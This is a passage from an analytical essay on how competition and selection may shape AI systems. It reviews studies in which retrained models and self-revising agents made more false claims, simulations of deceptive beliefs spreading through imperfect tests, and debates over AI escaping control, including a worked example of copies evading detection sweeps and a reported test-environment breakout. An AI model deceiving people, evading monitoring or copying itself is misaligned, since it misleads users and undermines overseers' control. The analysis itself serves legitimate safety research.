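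With this second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's in 55.9% of contests, and the share that misdescribed the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Its election messages won 54.9% of contests, and the share with false claims rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%, and the share with false claims nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

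Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harm. The two exceptions were for Llama on social media, where it won more contests while making fewer false claims, so success with an audience did not always require dishonesty. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, but even a small percentage could mean many false claims if a model wrote millions of advertisements.

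Human judges preferred the retrained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its sales gains were not limited to simulated customers. But the customers in training had no product description to check and never used what they bought, so the seller could win a sale by exaggerating without losing repeat business. Honesty might be more profitable in a market with returns, reviews and lawsuits.

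Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents rewrite their own instructions. Two agents competed for a contract, and only the agent itself knew its true abilities and costs. After a single session, an agent reflected on what had happened and revised its strategy. When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade lying, the share of contracts won rose from 2–10% to 20–48% across the six models, and the share of their turns containing a false claim rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

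Every model had already lied in at least 84% of sessions before revising anything. The revisions made lying more frequent, but the agents may also have won more contracts because their pitches improved in other ways. Prompts that encouraged honesty reduced the share of turns with a false claim to about 40% for two of the models. Yet those models then made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four without those prompts. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so these agents made more false claims in fewer turns.

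The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most agents deceive, a few honest ones could not become more common. To show this, researchers would have to put a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and let success determine how many copies each kind left. In the paper's experiment, one agent revised its instructions once. El and Zou's retraining involved a kind of selection among messages rather than agents, and it changed a single model. Both studies support the idea that competition can reward dishonesty, but neither shows honest agents dying out.

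### Two models of selection on aligned behaviour

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it behaves as people intend. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models what happens when people copy the systems that score best on tests of alignment. Each simulated system is a collection of "beliefs", not a language model. Each belief has a test score and a separate true value, which is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

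In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

where ρ is the correlation between test score and true value. If the test says nothing about true value, ρ is 0 and a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. At a correlation of 0.8, about 10% are. When systems with better scores left more copies, the deceptive share rose from 25% to about 35% at a correlation of 0. With a perfect test there were no deceptive beliefs to begin with, so the share stayed at zero. Selection removed harmful beliefs only as far as the test could detect them. This is the same problem as in the token market, where nobody was checking the answers.

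Under strong selection, mutation raised the population's average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96, but true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak. Making the test more accurate over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Combining this with new questions and mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. New questions alone reduced true value. These figures depend on invented distributions of beliefs, so they are not estimates of how many real systems are deceptive.

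Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show how selection could preserve a disposition that usually loses. Each generation, some copies of an agent complete their task and the rest follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In 80% of generations, the environment rewards the task, and in the other 20% it rewards conduct. The reward is the same for every copy. Those that made the right choice leave m copies each, and the others leave none. If a share f of the copies choose the task and p is the share of generations that reward it, the long-run growth rate is

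ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p.

Suppose m is 2. If 80% of copies choose the task, their number grows by about 21% a generation in the long run, compared with about 16% if 90% do. If all of them choose the task, their number doubles every generation until the first one that rewards conduct, when they all disappear. This happens on average in the fifth generation. Selection therefore favours keeping 20% of copies choosing conduct as insurance, even though it usually loses. This result depends on every copy facing the same risk. If the risks were independent, a population in which every copy chose the task would grow fastest.

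The number of copies each success produces, m, does not affect which mix wins. Raising m from 2 to 10 makes every population grow five times as much per generation, but the ratio between any two populations changes as before. Faster growth alone therefore doesn't weaken selection here, just as it cancels out of the relative-growth formula.

But Hanson's slack would also make failure less severe, which the all-or-nothing rule leaves out. If copies that chose wrongly still left one copy each, while successful ones left two, a population that always chose the task would grow by about 74% a generation, compared with 66% for the 80–20 mix. With no risk of extinction in this example, the mix would have no advantage to offset its slower growth, so selection would gradually eliminate the copies that followed it, and the minority value would lose its protection.

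The paper also considers agents that learn from experience how often people reward conduct. Suppose an agent has seen people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, and chooses in those proportions. If it then trains somewhere that rewards only the task, it will choose the task half the time after 80 more rewards. An agent with ten times as much human experience would need 800. But the first agent would choose the task 18% of the time, up from 10%, after only ten such rewards. Brennan and colleagues therefore warn that violations can increase well before an agent's main disposition changes. An agent that forgets old experience would change faster.

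### How to test the dreamtime claim directly

None of these experiments selected among deep values. A system prompt is a set of instructions that can be replaced in a second, whereas training shapes how a model behaves across thousands of situations. The runs were also short and the populations small. Researchers decided what earned a reward and what agents could gain by succeeding, and both choices matter a great deal for studying how slack affects selection.

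Letting agents buy copies of themselves could reverse the effect of higher pay in the token market. Suppose an answer earned 400 units instead of 100. A careful agent that used 309 tokens would make a profit of 91 a round, and a terse one that used 160 would make 240. If researchers replaced only bankrupt agents, as in the original experiment, both kinds would survive and careful work might last indefinitely. If agents could instead buy a copy for 1,000 units, the careful agent could afford one every 11 rounds and the terse agent one about every four. The ratio of terse to careful agents would then double roughly every seven rounds, even though both kinds were getting richer.

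A fairer test would let agents decide how to spend their surplus. Researchers could train versions of a model to care, to different degrees, about something unpaid, such as helping strangers. They could also train some versions to want many copies of themselves and others to want few. Agents would earn a living by doing jobs, then choose between buying copies and pursuing what they cared about. Copies would inherit their parent's training with small variations.

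The researchers would test all four combinations of slow or fast growth in customers' total spending and slow or fast copying of agents. Spending could outgrow the number of agents if copying were slow, leaving each agent with more slack, but fast copying could let the number of agents catch up and push pay down to running costs. Each combination would need a neutral version in which success did not affect which agents were copied.

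The experiment would mainly compare the growth rates of agents that cared about strangers and agents that did not. Hanson's account predicts a small difference when spending outgrows the population, and a larger one when fast copying uses up the surplus. If the difference were just as large in the rich population, because some agents spent their surplus on copies while others spent it on strangers, economic growth would not have relaxed selection on caring about strangers.

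The populations would have to be much larger than those used so far. In the neutral condition of the arithmetic experiment, about 13 of the 20 original lineages died out by chance within 25 rounds. If caring about strangers reduced an agent's growth rate by 5 percentage points per generation, the caring agents would take about 44 generations to fall from half the population to a tenth. Chance could easily hide a difference that small in a population of 20.

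At the end of the experiment, the researchers could check whether scarcity had changed the agents' values or only their behaviour. They would give every survivor more resources than it could use to copy itself, and see whether agents that had stopped helping strangers started helping them again.

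## Who decides which AI systems are copied

In the simulated markets, researchers decided which agents went bankrupt and which were copied. Companies decide which real AI systems to train and run, largely based on what customers will pay for. As long as people control this choice and can afford to consider more than cost, a value that brings in no money can survive in an AI system because someone wants it there.

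### Selfish machines and obedient dogs

In 2023 Hendrycks argued that market competition will favour selfish AI, even if nobody wants that result. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads it at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. An agent that the payroll and customer records have come to depend on will also outlast one that managers can easily remove.

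In Hendrycks's view, AI developers have repeatedly traded safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its makers could not look up why it chose a move. Language models then gained abilities that nobody had planned. AI systems have become less transparent, but they are not necessarily less safe, because a system that people can't understand may still do what they ask.

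Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They reply that dog breeding meets them too, and that it has produced many meek and obedient animals because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Selfishness helps animals reproduce in the wild, where no one chooses the parents. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models and reproduced.

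The two philosophers add that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, in which case the danger would come from what the breeders wanted.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of flying to answer the worry that competing breeders might produce something none of them wants. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer under commercial pressure.

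This comparison works best when the customer suffers from the failure. Passengers don't want to be on a plane that crashes, but a company may be happy with a sales agent that misleads other people. Boudry and Friederich concede two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list in advance the ways it might fail, and engineers understand a reactor far better than they understand a large AI model. They point out that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding heredity, but admit that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

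Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception is weaker. Hendrycks compares AI testing to the emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated with software that cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. A selfish AI could likewise behave well until its release. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. But selection can favour deception even without any aims. In Eicher's simulation, harmful beliefs spread because they scored well on an imperfect test, though the simulation included no intent to deceive.

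### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

Tierra, an experiment from the early 1990s, was a small ecosystem of short programs that copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Some soon became parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, although no one had designed them to. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are gradually moving towards an ecosystem of this kind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disagrees because the agents have to pass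 coding tests that humans chose, and he compares the researchers to corn breeders.

The biologists' main objection to the comparison with dogs is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape, whereas farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its record is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

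Müller and colleagues also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and modify and copy it. Even if the developer selected for docility, later users may select for popularity or for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, and that breeders with different tastes select for different traits. But whatever their other tastes, nearly everyone who runs an AI system wants it to cost less. A trait that costs money and pleases nobody in particular could therefore disappear from every breed at once, as careful working disappeared from the token market.

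Both sides expect serious trouble if AI systems start to copy themselves without human permission. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Suppose a million rogue copies are running and 1,000 of them are wary, meaning they can sometimes tell when someone is searching for them. A sweep deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and half of the wary ones, leaving 999 ordinary copies and 500 wary ones. If the survivors multiply back to a million, about a third of them are wary. A second sweep with the same deletion rates would remove only 83% of the population, and nearly all the survivors would be wary.

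Boudry agrees that such systems would be very hard to eliminate. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the rogue ones. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but mentions an exception in early humans, who drove several large animals to extinction because they were so much more intelligent than their prey.

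In the summer, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism with a reply dated 2 July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and can easily miss a rare failure. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it. At ten million uses a day, it would happen about ten times a day. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible.

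They conclude that governments should act before scientists agree on the danger. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks this kind of precaution has a bad record, since it delayed nuclear power and a genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. He also denies that current models deceive in the biological sense, because fooling people doesn't affect how many copies of a deployed model are made. This claim is too strong, because if users prefer a model that flatters them, flattery affects how many copies the company runs, whether or not the model has any stake in being copied. The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

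A ban needs a way to recognise such agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether its memories or instructions persist in them, how the copies come to vary, what rewards some over others, and what they can reach through browsers, cloud services or robots. Developers would record each agent's lineage and have to be able to revoke every version, and no agent would be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself. Revoking a version may have little effect on downloaded copies, because the owner of a computer can ignore the order.

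### Who chooses today

The few companies that can afford to train the most capable models decide which of these models exist and how many copies to run. When a customer sends a request, the company's computers run the model until the task is finished. The copy doesn't need a wage to keep running and doesn't choose whether to make another copy. If a newer model does the same work more cheaply, the company usually retires the old one.

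Customers influence these decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, and explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That August it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, but so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. OpenAI made the decision both times, and in April it rejected behavior that its customers' ratings had encouraged.

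AI systems can also influence later systems without copying themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants, inheritance of learned improvements, and searches for improvements that agents direct themselves. A developer uses the first two when it trains several models on an older model's output and keeps the best. If agents decide which improvements to try, people may still approve the final model, but they can choose only from the options the agents produced.

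An AI agent that paid for its own computing would be closer to Hanson's copied lawyer. Developers have given some agents digital wallets to buy services, including computing time, but no population of agents is known to support itself and multiply as it prospers. Boudry wrote in 2026 that AI had been domesticated for its whole history. One of his readers objected that OpenAI models had already broken out of a test environment, stolen credentials and set up many short-lived workspaces on outside services. That is a serious loss of control, but it would amount to evolution only if copies persisted, varied and passed on the traits that helped them spread.

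For now, then, the slack that matters most belongs to the developers who decide which AI systems are copied. A developer with slack can give up some performance for safety. Suppose a company's last model scored 30% on a hacking test and its next one would score 90%. If the company leaves material about cyberattacks out of the training data and the new model scores 80%, it loses a sixth of the improvement, but its customers still get a much better model than before.

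Fast progress makes such a sacrifice easier, but how much the company can give up also depends on its rivals. If another company offers an equally good model with the full hacking score, and customers care about that score, an improvement from 30% to 80% won't protect the company from losing them. Most customers probably don't buy a model for its skill at breaking into computers, so the company would lose little by this sacrifice. Giving up a tenth of the model's ability to write ordinary software would be much harder.

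If the company also published the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power could train the missing skills back in and distribute the result. The company would have used its slack to choose what kind of model to release, but it would no longer control the versions other people made from it.

### How people could lose the choice

People might also lose this control without any AI system escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies and governments serve people because they need them, and this argument also applies to the selection of AI systems. A company that replaces workers with AI saves money, and one that refuses may lose to a competitor. As wages become a smaller part of income, companies sell less to people and more to other automated companies, so people's preferences have less influence on which AI systems spread.

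The balance of spending on AI could shift quickly. Suppose people who insist on honest AI systems account for 80% of spending, and their spending grows by 3% a year. Automated companies account for the other 20%, buy whatever is cheapest, and increase their spending by 20% a year. The two groups spend equal amounts after nine years, and after 20 years people account for only 16%. People still want honest systems and have more money to spend on them, but developers now earn most of their income from buyers who don't care whether the systems are honest.

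People could slow this down with laws, such as one requiring honesty in every AI system sold, unless the companies that profit from automation used their wealth to block them. International rivalry adds another pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe that giving weapons to AI carries a 10% risk of losing control, while refusing means certain defeat in a war. They might accept the risk even if they hated it, and so might their opponents. In both cases people still make every decision, but competition has made all the alternatives too damaging to choose.

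Automated companies might pay for honesty in AI systems, as human buyers do, because they also lose money when a supplier cheats them. They would have less reason to pay for an AI system's concern for human welfare or its love of music.

### Limits on copying

The problem changes if digital minds can own property and decide whether to copy themselves. Hendrycks would avoid this situation by giving AI systems no rights for several decades and by not building systems that can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, want to welcome digital minds and consider their welfare, but also to regulate how those minds reproduce. They warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and voters.

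There are two practical reasons to limit the copying of AI systems. If each digital mind had a vote, someone who could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause could win any election. And a country that guaranteed every mind an income could not afford unlimited copying. If 1,000 digital minds doubled every month, there would be more than eight million after 13 months. Human populations can also outgrow a welfare system, but this takes generations, which leaves time to change the rules.

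A limit on copying would keep wages above running costs by making workers scarce. It works only if it stops people from running unlicensed copies anywhere those copies could compete for the same jobs. If one country lets its companies copy AI systems freely, they can sell the same work for little more than the cost of hardware. Other countries then have to exclude those services, lose the business or drop their own limits.

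Large violations would be easier to find than small ones, because digital minds need electricity. If each mind used one kilowatt, a million of them would use as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, while a thousand could hide in an office building. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that society must be able to see what happens on any computer that can run a digital mind, including private ones. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, which would search the whole computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. Encryption might still let owners hide some of what they were running.

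Hanson objects that limits favour whoever is best at evading them, just as the sweep left only wary copies. If inspectors miss a few violators, those few have the whole market for cheap labour to themselves. He also objects to the purpose of such controls, because he thinks free competition among digital minds would repair cultural evolution. A limit on the number of minds need not prevent that repair. A thousand licensed minds could still develop different cultures, though poverty and death would play a smaller part in selecting among those cultures.

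### An endowment for each new mind

A government could require anyone who creates a digital mind to give it enough capital to live on, instead of fixing the number of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the danger that this rule would address. When a better version of a mind appears, a computer's owner can delete the old mind and start the new one at once. Competition could therefore produce enormous numbers of minds that might have lived for centuries but that their owners erase after a few months. Paying for their upkeep out of taxes would not solve this, because the number of claimants could grow without limit, whereas an endowment requirement makes the creator of each mind pay for it.

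Hanson's contract lawyers each cost $10 a day to run, and clients spend $10,000 a day in total, so unrestricted copying leads to 1,000 lawyers who earn $10 a day each. If the law required each lawyer to have an endowment that covered its running costs forever, the endowment would have to be $73,000, assuming a 5% annual return. An investor would then create a lawyer only if its work brought in $10 a day for the hardware and another $10 as a normal return on the $73,000. The price of a lawyer would settle at $20 a day, and clients would hire 500. Each lawyer's work would pay for its hardware, so the $10 a day from its endowment would be slack that could cover its running costs if it lost its job.

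One investor who ignores the rule can sell lawyers for half that price. Clients who don't ask questions will switch, and the lawyers created under the rule will survive but lose their work. Someone could also obey the rule and then persuade or trick the new minds into giving the money back. Trustees who paid out only the running costs could prevent that, but they would be a tempting target for thieves. Inflation or a financial crash could also wipe out the capital.

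The rule slows selection among the lawyers without stopping it. A lawyer that saves its whole $10 a day can pay for a new lawyer after about 14 years and make it a copy of itself, while one that spends the money on music never can. If savers keep reinvesting and their copies do the same, they will eventually outnumber the music lovers, though the music lovers will still be comfortable. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how many copies each mind could pay for.

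Hanson's account of copying suggests an objection to the endowment rule, which would prevent the 500 lawyers from existing in order to make other lives richer. The original lawyer agreed to be copied because she thought the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy might think so too. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent settles the matter, because a manufacturer could design minds to consent, or make millions of copies of one unusually compliant person. Their doubt is stronger for minds built to order than for a person who has thought it over and wants a twin, even one who would be poor.

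### Shared ownership of scarce inputs

Digital minds that jointly owned land, energy and computers could keep the rent from them. If the 1,000 accountants who paid a total of $6,000 a day in rent owned their site in equal shares, each would have $6 a day of slack.

How the law treats new copies then matters a great deal. Suppose every mind receives an equal share of the rent, and one accountant replaces itself with 1,000 copies that each run at a thousandth of normal speed. On Hanson's assumption that cost is proportional to speed, the copies need no more hardware than the original. There are now 1,999 minds, each entitled to about $3 a day, so one accountant's copies collect about half the rent. Other accountants would have to do the same or lose their income.

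The law could prevent this by making copies divide their original's share. The thousand slow accountants would then have $6 a day between them, and nobody else would lose anything. But if every mind has a vote, the copies hold 1,000 of the 1,999 votes and can bring back equal shares. Common ownership therefore needs protection from majority votes as well as from theft. Hanson's warning about reproduction permits also applies here. If minds get their shares through politics, selection will favour those that are good at politics.

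Owning today's scarce inputs might not be enough in any case. Bostrom and Shulman point out that nearly all future resources, even within the solar system, are in space, where present property law provides no stable framework. A society that reached them first could outgrow all the others and take what it wanted. They suggest agreeing on minimum shares in advance. One proposal would give every person at least a quadrillionth of the resources humanity can reach. Eight billion such shares would total less than a thousandth of 1% of those resources, yet each would make its owner richer than anyone can be today. Shares that small would take almost nothing from other claimants, but their owners would be in a weak position among much stronger neighbours if nobody enforced the agreement.

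### Treaties and a world authority

Each of these rules fails if a powerful country or company can stay outside it. In his 2023 paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers how people might avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread through competition without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. He names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

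Cooperation has to survive changes of government and the temptation to cheat. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival powers could build an AI system whose only purpose is to enforce a treaty, and copy it exactly so that its commitment never weakens. But both sides would need to trust the system. If they build it together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could build it alone and let the other inspect it, but only if it has the skill to do so.

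Hendrycks proposes an alliance of AI systems and humans that would restrain any member that tried to dominate. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The alliance works only while no single system is stronger than all the others together, and it would be catastrophic if the AI members combined against the humans. Müller and colleagues want centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They are right that partial control selects for systems that escape it, but no government has ever achieved complete control over anything people can copy at home.

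A world government, like the singleton Bostrom described, could enforce limits on copying, endowments and property shares everywhere, provided it could keep settlers in space under the same law. Hanson objects that it would also end competition between societies, which he thinks keeps them from drifting. A treaty that governed only copying and weapons would leave more room for societies to differ, and for badly run ones to lose members to better ones. But someone would still need the power to punish violators, and whoever had it may be able to make demands beyond the treaty.

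If defence were much easier than attack, limits on copying would not require anyone to hold so much power. A region could keep its own limits, even beside a much larger neighbour full of minds at subsistence. Its share of the world's wealth would shrink, but it could remain rich, as the losing investor did in Yan's model. It would still have to keep its neighbour's cheaper workers out of its markets and stop its own citizens from secretly copying minds.
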